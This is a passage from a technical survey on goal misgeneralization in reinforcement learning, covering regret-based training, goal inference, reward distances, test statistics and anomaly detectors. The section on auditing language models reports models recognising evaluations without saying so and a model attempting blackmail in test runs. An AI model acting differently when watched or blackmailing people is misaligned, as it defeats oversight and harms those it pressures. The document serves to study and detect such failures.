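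Even a small share of training levels that separate the goals can be enough. In CoinRun, where agents usually ran past a coin that had moved, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Goal generalization improved greatly, and larger shares helped more. Their maze agent kept its preference for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere in a far larger share of levels, but an agent that goes to the corner first loses little reward when the cheese is nearby. The effect of distinguishing situations therefore depends on how common they are and how much reward an agent loses in them by following the proxy.

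### A definition of the shift

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which levels separate the proxy goal from the true goal. A level θ is one configuration of the environment, such as a particular maze. It is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than C. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, since every policy scores zero on the true goal.

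A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a tuple ⟨α, β, C, Λ_train, Λ_deploy⟩ with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. Λ_train and Λ_deploy are the distributions of levels in training and deployment. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of Λ_train and a share β of Λ_deploy, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. In the cheese example, α is 0.01, β is 1, and C can be any number below 1.

### Average return and worst-case regret

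Let V(π; Λ) be the average true return of a policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V*(Λ) be the best possible average. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may return any policy within ε of the best. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return on a fixed Λ_train. If α ≤ ε, at least one of the policies it may return is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

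V(π; Λ_train) ≥ V*(Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < V*(Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. The theorem doesn't account for inductive bias, so it proves that goal misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is. If α is zero, the condition holds even when ε is zero, so even perfect optimisation can't rule out misgeneralization. This agrees with what Friedl and colleagues proved about ambiguous training environments.

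The second theorem replaces the average with a worst case. The regret of π in a level is G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ), and G(π; Λ) is its average over a distribution. Training for *minimax expected regret* looks for the policy that minimises

max G(π; Λ), where the maximum is over all distributions of levels.

A policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any deployment distribution, so V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ V*(Λ_deploy) − ε. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, which rules it out however rare such mazes are.

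The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, so a policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes still counts as optimal. The guarantee also covers only levels that the environment can represent, so training in a simulator without rain gives no assurance about how the agent will behave in rain.

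### How an adversary finds the rare levels

In practice, a second program called an *adversary* chooses the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from Λ_train, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 with the highest regret in a buffer. It alternates between this and training the agent on levels from the buffer. Once the agent reliably reaches the corner, its regret in mazes with the cheese there falls towards zero. If it ignores the cheese, its regret stays high in the other mazes, so those accumulate in the buffer without anyone having to specify the proxy. ACCEL works the same way but also makes random edits to the levels it trains on, such as moving walls, so it can turn one rare level into many similar ones.

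An adversary that only looked for low scores would fail, because the lowest scores come from unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret and from which an agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues built such an adversary for the cheese maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of its buffer in most settings, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

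The main experiments used three small maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one game the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

| Game | Share at which ordinary training succeeded | Training on high-regret levels |
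|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares when regret was exact, but did poorly when it was estimated |

ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. At a share of 0.001%, 200 million steps of ordinary training would include only about 16 distinguishing levels if every level took the full 128 steps allowed. The edits in these experiments could copy a distinguishing level but couldn't create one from an ordinary level. When the researchers allowed edits that could create one, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in Λ_train.

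These thresholds won't apply to other systems. In the dish game, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the proxy easier to learn. When the input encoded each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even if only a small share of training situations distinguished the goals. Training will therefore probably require more of these situations when the proxy is prominent in the system's inputs.

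Choosing levels by regret roughly doubled the training time, but spending that time on more ordinary training is a poor substitute. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, ordinarily trained agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they were less robust even after 1,500 million steps than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual regret-based agents on 122 cheese positions in the same maze, and some that usually found the cheese still missed it in certain places.

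### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this score with a program that solved every maze, checking 21,600 possible orders of collection in Keys and Chests. Nobody has such a program for a robot on a city pavement, so regret there would have to be estimated. The researchers' estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there.

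In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high score there by luck. Suppose it spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one of three chests before time runs out. If it has never done better in that level, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. The adversary then discards the level that would have corrected the agent. The faulty estimates harmed ACCEL's results more than PLR's, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to choose levels based on them.

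Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose estimating regret from the critic's predictions of future reward, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a lucky run. If the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze, 0.8 when the agent is next to a key, and 0.1 after it has wandered off, the agent seems to have missed out on about 0.7 in reward. The score averages many such gaps. The researchers tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. Such mazes are rare among random ones, much like distinguishing levels. PLR did extremely poorly with older estimates, but with the new one it outperformed every other existing method. A generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it did better still, and its lead grew in larger mazes, but it took about four times as long to train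 as PLR or ACCEL.

Mead and colleagues didn't test for goal misgeneralization, and their method could hide it. They set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, because an overoptimistic critic can make an impossible level look promising. But an agent with a firmly established proxy may never solve a level that distinguishes the proxy from the true goal, so that level would also score zero. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by *learnability* instead of estimated regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level, so it is also zero for levels the agent never solves. The estimate based on the agent's best score has the same weakness. These methods all rely on the agent sometimes reaching the true goal by accident, which happens less often as the agent gets better at pursuing the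 proxy. A scripted controller or a separately trained agent could show that some of these levels are solvable.

### Two assumptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include levels that distinguish the goals once those levels have been identified. This is reasonable for a simulator that can set the robot's charge and the crowd's density independently, but less so for a system that learns from recorded data.

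They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels, though they acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in rare cases. An adversary could make such an error much worse. If the reward does not account for lava, an agent that walks round it has positive regret, because the written reward favours the shortcut. The adversary would replay those levels until the agent learned to cross the lava. Someone should therefore check what the reward favours in the levels that collect in the buffer.

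### Choosing among several rewards

Sometimes engineers can observe the new situations but have no reward for them. Shah and colleagues suggested keeping every learned function that fits the training data and deferring to a person wherever the functions' outputs differ. In 2023, the paper *CoinRun* tried a version of this on the game CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and recorded images without any reward. An algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures.

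After 100,000 steps of further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. When nobody chose a reward, an agent that maximised the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.4% of levels. Averaging helped because an agent can often collect the coin and then continue to the end of the level. It would be less useful for a van that has to choose between staying in its lane and keeping a person safe. The algorithm is proprietary, which limits what other engineers can learn from the result.

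Later work focuses more on what to ask people. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot choose its own questions. It first infers from a person's demonstrations which features they taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person which of two movements is better, choosing the pair it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. These pairs tend to differ in the neglected features.

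In simulation, this method beat standard question selection by an average of 13% across 20 set-ups after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. It also produced better rewards in a study with 12 people, and telling participants which feature to focus on improved them further, but the researchers had given the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, when the robot wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, it started with a worse reward and needed extra answers to recover.

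Telling people to focus on one feature is risky when the open question is a trade-off. If they ignore everything else, their answers don't show how to balance that feature against the rest. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance under such instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant in the study was also unsure how much priority to give the feature. The van's training left open how to balance lane-keeping against distance, so asking whether people prefer more distance would reveal little about that balance. The question has to make people choose between the two, for example by showing one drive that stays in lane but passes close to a person and another that leaves the lane to go around them.

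### A language model as the judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to find the proxy and correct it. They trained an agent in mazes with the cheese near the upper right corner, paused training two thirds of the way through, showed 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4 Turbo, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the response included the point that the training couldn't separate the cheese from its location.

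The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random and formed 1,800 pairs of runs. GPT-4 judged which run in each pair was better. It tended to pick the second run, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these judgments, then finished training the agent in the original mazes with this model as its reward. This agent did better in mazes with randomly placed cheese than an agent that kept the original reward, for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region.

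Nait El Barj and Sautory's method produced no gain when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner. A better judge wouldn't have helped, because the agent finished its training in mazes where both goals led to the same place. If engineers can generate mazes with the cheese elsewhere and have a reliable reward for them, training the agent directly in those mazes is simpler. They designed the method for cases where that isn't possible.

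They also found that GPT-4 could correctly tell whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time but could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. The figures are out of date, but the finding that a model can judge a task without being able to do it is still useful. More recent methods use language models for a narrower task. Merker and colleagues use one to filter out irrelevant features, while people choose between behaviours.

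### Deciding what to add

Before changing the training set, an engineer can check whether a policy that follows a proxy could still achieve the current score. Such a policy lowers the average score by about α times its average loss in the situations that distinguish the goals. Suppose the delivery robot scores 0.02 below the best possible average, and a low battery coincides with a dense crowd in 0.5% of its training episodes (α = 0.005). Even if following the proxy lost the whole score of 1 in those episodes, the average would fall by only 0.005. That loss could easily be part of the 0.02 shortfall, so the score gives almost no evidence about which goal the robot learned.

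1. List the goals that fit the training, in terms of the system's actual inputs. Include everything that training held constant and every pair of features that varied together.
2. For each proxy, construct a situation where it requires a different action from the intended goal, and estimate how much true reward the proxy loses there. Start with the proxies that lose the most.
3. Calculate the reward for both actions in each situation. If the reward favours the wrong one, correct it before adding the situation.
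4. Break up accidental correlations by drawing features independently. If 20% of episodes have a low battery and 25% have a dense crowd, independent draws will combine them in 5%. One varied episode can separate several pairs of goals at once.
5. If that isn't enough, raise the share of distinguishing situations to about 10%, the highest threshold in the maze games, and compare the results at 5% and 20%. Keep plenty of ordinary situations too. Agents that trained only on the unusual levels of Keys and Chests did worse in the usual ones.
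6. Mix the new situations in from the start. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* kept preferences from their first stage of training through a second, so a short correction at the end may leave the proxy partly in place.
7. Use an adversary to look for proxies that nobody listed. Allow edits that can change the relation between the goals, such as moving the cheese, and record which levels it selects. If it selects few distinguishing levels of the kinds already listed, suspect the regret estimate.
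8. If training can't include a distinguishing situation, ask people to choose between the two actions in it and add their answer to the objective. The policy will still have had no practice there, so keep it out of such situations or have a fallback controller take over.

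## Testing for a shift before deployment

Training on distinguishing situations makes a policy more likely to learn the intended goal, but only a test can show whether it did. The test must use situations that the developers kept out of training, because the policy may have learned the right choice only for the crowds or mazes it trained on.

1. Start from the rival goals already listed for training. Define each one, and the intended goal, precisely enough to score an action.
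2. Build new states in which these goals call for different actions.
3. Fix the number of tests and the pass mark before running any of them.
4. Run the frozen policy with the sensors and settings it will use in service. Record every choice, including failures to act.
5. Infer which goal best explains the choices, separately for familiar and unfamiliar states.
6. Compare the two results with each other to detect an objective shift, and with the intended goal to judge whether the shift is a failure.

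### Inferring the goal from recorded choices

Let τ be a recorded path and R a candidate reward. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

A common choice is to make P(τ | R) proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so that paths with higher reward are more likely but mistakes remain possible.

Suppose the delivery robot meets dense crowds on a low battery. Under the intended weights, the reward for going round is 0.15 higher than for cutting through. If the weights on charge and distance are swapped, the reward for cutting through is 0.18 higher. With rewards multiplied by 10, the robot has an 18% chance of cutting through under the intended weights and an 86% chance under the swapped ones. The engineer can estimate this multiplier from how consistently the robot chooses in familiar states. If the robot cuts through in seven of ten trials, the odds are about 270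 to 1 in favour of the swapped weights.

If the robot cuts through five times in ten, neither goal fits, so the list of rivals is probably missing one. A robot with the intended weights would cut through five or more times only about 2% of the time, and one with the swapped weights would cut through five or fewer times less than 1% of the time. The odds are 2.8 to 1 in favour of the intended weights, but they aren't reassuring because they only compare these two goals. The engineer should look for what the five bad cases have in common, then test the resulting hypothesis on fresh states. Pairwise preference tests like those on the maze agents help because they can show whether any single set of scores explains all the choices.

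### Agent or device

A policy that makes bad choices may have no goal at all. The test for this by Langosco and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compares an *agent*, which pursues some reward, with a *device*, an unoptimised rule that maps observations to actions. It averages the probability of the recorded path over candidate rewards R and candidate rules d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d)

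"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its paths there. Here, p_agent is the probability of the policy's actions if it is an agent planning toward a goal, and p_device is their probability if it is a device that maps inputs to outputs without one.

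They checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward pays out on one accessible square, and the agent heads for that square with occasional random moves. Each device is a small lookup table that takes in only the type of cell ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). In the results, a smaller number means a better explanation:

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
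|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second and fourth paths look equally purposeful, so an engineer has to combine the test with the score. Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with scripts, not trained networks, so the experiment supports the definition more than it shows how to apply it. If the policy's real goal is missing from the candidate rewards, a purposeful path can look like a device's. In a larger system, where the full sums can't be computed, an engineer can still compare the best-fitting goal with a few simple rules, such as "keep going straight" or "repeat the last action".

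### Short tests and their assumptions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that any robot could take, like a standard driving test. They assume that the robot acts optimally for a weighted sum of features, and that the tester uses the same features. Each question asks which of two paths the robot prefers, and each answer rules out some possible weights. In a small island world, where the goal is worth 50, each land cell −1 and each water cell −50, two questions are enough. A robot that would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and would rather cross land than water, will behave optimally there by the tester's standard.

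Most trained policies can't answer such questions and can only act. Brown and colleagues point out that actions alone never prove exact alignment, because a policy that chooses partly at random may act differently the next time. Tests based on actions can still be accurate. In random grid worlds, tests along a few highly informative paths were nearly always right. They also took fewer queries than testing every state where the best action is much better than the average one, since many of those states matter for the same reason. In a driving simulation, a test with six comparisons classified every robot correctly when a program supplied the tester's preferences. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

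Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. The proof assumes that the tester can build any environment and read off the robot's whole policy in it and, more importantly, that the robot maximises one fixed reward everywhere. The cheese-seeking policy that Mini and colleagues studied may well not meet that second condition, because its preference for cheese varied with how far away the cheese was. Short tests are therefore better suited to systems that plan with an explicit reward than to policies that may contain several competing goals.

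### Distances between reward functions

When a system contains a learned reward model, an engineer can compare that model directly with the intended reward, which can reveal errors that don't show in the system's behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

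Their measure is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any potential from each reward, the kind of addition described earlier that leaves the best policy unchanged. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

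Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times its EPIC distance from the true reward. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K limits how many times more likely a transition can be under the best policies than under the coverage distribution. If every reward is +1 or −1, regret can never exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8K). If a transition makes up a thousandth of the coverage distribution but the best policy is certain to make it at a particular step, K must be at least 1,000, and the distance would have to be below 0.000125. In practice, EPIC is more useful for comparing reward models than for guaranteeing that one will lead to low regret.

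EPIC also pairs states at random, including states that could never follow each other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are often inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's actual transitions.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between reward functions that also ignore differences that average out over an action's possible outcomes. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

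STARC needs the environment's dynamics, or at least samples of what follows each action, and its result applies only to that environment. In the earlier braking example, the two rewards have a distance of zero on dry roads but not on ice, so the engineer should use the dynamics expected in service. Estimates from samples can also be far off. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and an equivalent version of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, and those in between came out in the expected order, so the estimates were useful for ranking rewards but not for checking them against a fixed threshold.

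All these measures require two reward functions. If a policy has no reward model, evaluators have to infer one of the functions from the policy's behaviour, and the distance is only as accurate as that inference.

### Auditing language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried this kind of inference on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained models' output with the original models' output. They calculated a probability distribution over reward weights rather than a single answer, and narrowed it with five batches of data.

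They then used the inferred reward to train an original model. With the reward from the first batch, the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier itself did. An inferred objective can therefore fit the data but still be too underspecified to trust.

The method also flags unfamiliar text. The uncertainty of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. However, Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of text features, and the variance of such a sum grows with the size of the features almost by construction, so a flag shows that the text is unusual but not that the model's goal is different there. *IR³* (2026) combines a similar inference with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to locate the features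 of the recovered reward that encourage cheating.

Interpretability can also help show whether a model recognised the test. If it did, its behaviour may not carry over to real use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a scenario for a test without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that recognition measured this way exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never mentioned a test. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that another model attempted blackmail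 in some runs of a scenario when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition.

The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, and an assessor should do the same. Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

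### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of states. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For 300 tests without a failure, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. It can be approximated as 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
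|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The engineer can allow for one failure, but must decide to do so before testing starts. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% then takes 473 tests. The acceptable rate depends on how often the situation arises. A robot that fails in 1% of crowds and meets 20 crowds a day has an 18% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

Three hundred decisions from three trips are closer to three independent tests than to 300, because decisions within a trip share the same streets, battery and weather. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so if developers try ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Each retest therefore needs new states, and developers need to record every attempt. A strict test can also reject a good system. One with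 a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests.

The bigger limitation is that the result applies only to states drawn the same way as the test states. If low-battery crowds make up 0.5% of ordinary trips, a random sample of 300 trips has a 22% chance of containing none. A robot that drives into every such crowd could therefore pass. The calculation would still be correct, because the robot's overall failure rate is 0.5%, below the 1% limit. But the rate would rise to 5% if low-battery crowds became ten times as common.

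It is better to run a separate set of tests for each kind of distinguishing state. If there are ten kinds and the assessor wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, each kind needs 528 clean tests instead of 299. The assessor can then multiply each limit by the expected share of that kind of state in service. This method gives no limit for states that nobody thought to generate.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

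When assessors cannot test a system in the new states, they have to predict its choices there from its behaviour in training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on such predictions that hold even with unlimited data.

One approach assumes that the system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of its environment. The system is *grounded* in an environment if that model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. An observer can record the decisions and their outcomes but can't inspect the model. The *preference gap* of one decision over another is the utility the system expects from the first in the new environment minus the utility it expects from the second. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer can rule out a decision only if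 some alternative has a positive gap over it under every internal model that fits the observations.

In the simplest case, the new environment fixes one variable at a value z, outcomes are either good or bad, and the system has no other information about the case. The smallest possible gap in favour of decision d over decision d* is then

P_d(z, good) + P_d*(z, bad) − 1,

where P_d(z, good) is the share of training cases with value z and a good outcome when the system chooses d. The observer can rule out d* if and only if this is above zero for some d.

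Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have one blood-pressure condition and 60% have another. Treatment 1 works for everyone in the first group, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The new patients take a second drug that gives them all the first condition. Treatment 1 may not be the better choice for the new patients, because the 60% may differ from the 40% in ways nobody recorded, and nobody has seen how the 60% respond to either treatment once a drug changes their blood pressure.

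| Treatment | Success already observed in the condition | Possible success once everyone is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the same records and lead to opposite choices.

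The formula is more restrictive than the example suggests. When the decision doesn't affect the variable, the lower bound can be positive only if the new condition held in more than half of the training cases. For a delivery robot that encountered crowds while low on battery in 0.5% of its training cases, the bound is at most −0.99, which provides almost no information.

Data from several environments can narrow the range. The observer can calculate a lower bound from each pair of environments in which the system is grounded, using one environment for each decision, and keep the highest bound. Suppose the robot also trains in a simulator where every crowd is dense and the battery is low in 70% of cases. If going round leads to a low battery and a good outcome in 65% of cases there, and cutting through leads to a low battery and a bad outcome in 60%, the lower bound is 0.65 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.25.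 The observer can now rule out cutting through. The simulator helps because its crowds are always dense and its battery is often low, so the new combination is common there.

No amount of training data helps if the nature of the change is completely unknown. Bellot and colleagues prove that when the system learns that some mechanism in its environment has changed, but not how, the gap can be as low as −1 for every pair of decisions. Partial knowledge of the new environment helps a little. If the observer and the medical AI both know that 90% of a new group of patients will have the blood-pressure condition, the lower bound on the gap is about −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0.

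Weaker assumptions about the system widen the range again. If its beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If it pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the real outcome is good, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to the real outcome, the gap is unconstrained. This case matters most for goal misgeneralization, because the assessor is worried that the system is pursuing a proxy.

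Bellot and colleagues consider every internal model that fits the data, however contrived, but real training favours some solutions over others. Their theorems therefore limit what an assessor can prove from behaviour, but engineers can still make useful guesses, as Brown and Young did for maze agents. Knowing the causes can also help. If nothing hidden influenced both blood pressure and recovery, and the medical AI's model reflected this, the observer could expect treatment 1 to succeed every time and treatment 0 half the time, and could rule out treatment 0.

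### What an assessor can sign

An assessor can sign a statement about a frozen system, a described way of generating states and a defined failure. For the delivery robot, it might read: "When the robot meets a crowd on low battery in this simulator, with this version of the policy and these sensors, it cuts through less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence." The assessor can add that the intended goal explains the robot's choices better than each listed rival does, and give the odds for each. If the operator guarantees that no more than 5% of trips will involve such crowds, the assessor can also sign that they will cause failures on fewer than 0.05% of trips, provided each trip involves at most one such crowd and the simulator is reasonably accurate to the street.

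The assessor shouldn't certify that the robot "has the right goal", because a goal nobody listed may produce the same behavior as the intended one in every state tested. Passing every test also doesn't show that the robot is safe in unfamiliar states generally. Asking a language model what it would do can't replace testing it, because its answer may not match its actions. If an important state can't be tested, the assessor should exclude it from the approval and specify what will keep the system out of that state or what will take over if it gets there.

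## Detecting a shift in operation and responding to it

An assessor's approval covers only the kinds of state that someone tested, and a system in service will eventually meet others. Engineers often add a monitor that estimates how unfamiliar the current state is, but an unfamiliar state doesn't always shift the objective, and a shift can occur in a state that looks familiar. Fresh snow may look unlike anything in the delivery robot's training, and the robot may still keep its distance from people as intended. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels in an otherwise ordinary level, but an agent whose goal is to reach the coin will then act differently from one whose goal is to reach the end.

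A novelty detector does not show which goal a policy is pursuing, so it can raise a false alarm or miss a policy that is competently doing the wrong thing. To catch an objective shift, engineers also need to monitor the system's weights or its choices.

### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

Engineers fit a detector to recordings of familiar operation. The detector then scores each state or short run of states and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

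Distance-based detectors measure how far a state lies from the average familiar state. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the variables normally move together:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the state, μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the delivery robot's charge and the density of the crowd had a correlation of 0.8 in training, because it met crowds around noon with a full battery. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, z is 2.5, which is ordinary. If the crowd is just as dense but the charge is 1.5 standard deviations below average, z is 22.5. With normally distributed data, a familiar state would score that high about once in 77,000 times, although neither reading is unusual on its own.

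Density-based detectors estimate how common states like the current one were in the recordings, and flag the current state if such states were rare. They do not require familiar states to form a single elliptical cloud. Estimating this becomes difficult when a state has many variables, because even a large set of recordings will not contain most combinations of values.

Some changes alter the effect of an action while every state still looks normal, as when a worn brake takes longer to stop the robot. Detectors based on prediction error learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, then score the difference between the prediction and the outcome. An autoencoder instead compresses and reconstructs a state, and the score is the reconstruction error. Other detectors train several predictors and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ where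 there was little training data, though the predictors can also make the same error.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes that last. At each step it adds the amount by which some measurement e exceeds its normal average ν, minus an allowance k for ordinary variation:

g = max(0, previous g + e − ν − k).

Isolated blips fade away because the total can't fall below zero, while a small persistent excess accumulates until it triggers an alarm.

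### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compare eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The prediction-error detector had the highest average across the nine faults, 0.874, followed by a detector that computes statistics over a moving window, at 0.839. CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than guessing.

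The averages hide large differences between faults. For seven of the nine faults, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC, how long it took to raise an alarm, and how often normal steps would trigger a false alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
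| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 50.9% |
| Every movement is exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.927 | 297.3 | 17.0% |
| Exaggeration builds up gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 326.1 | 48.7% |
| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 322.8 | 84.6% |
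| Movement is exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 334.0 | 87.6% |

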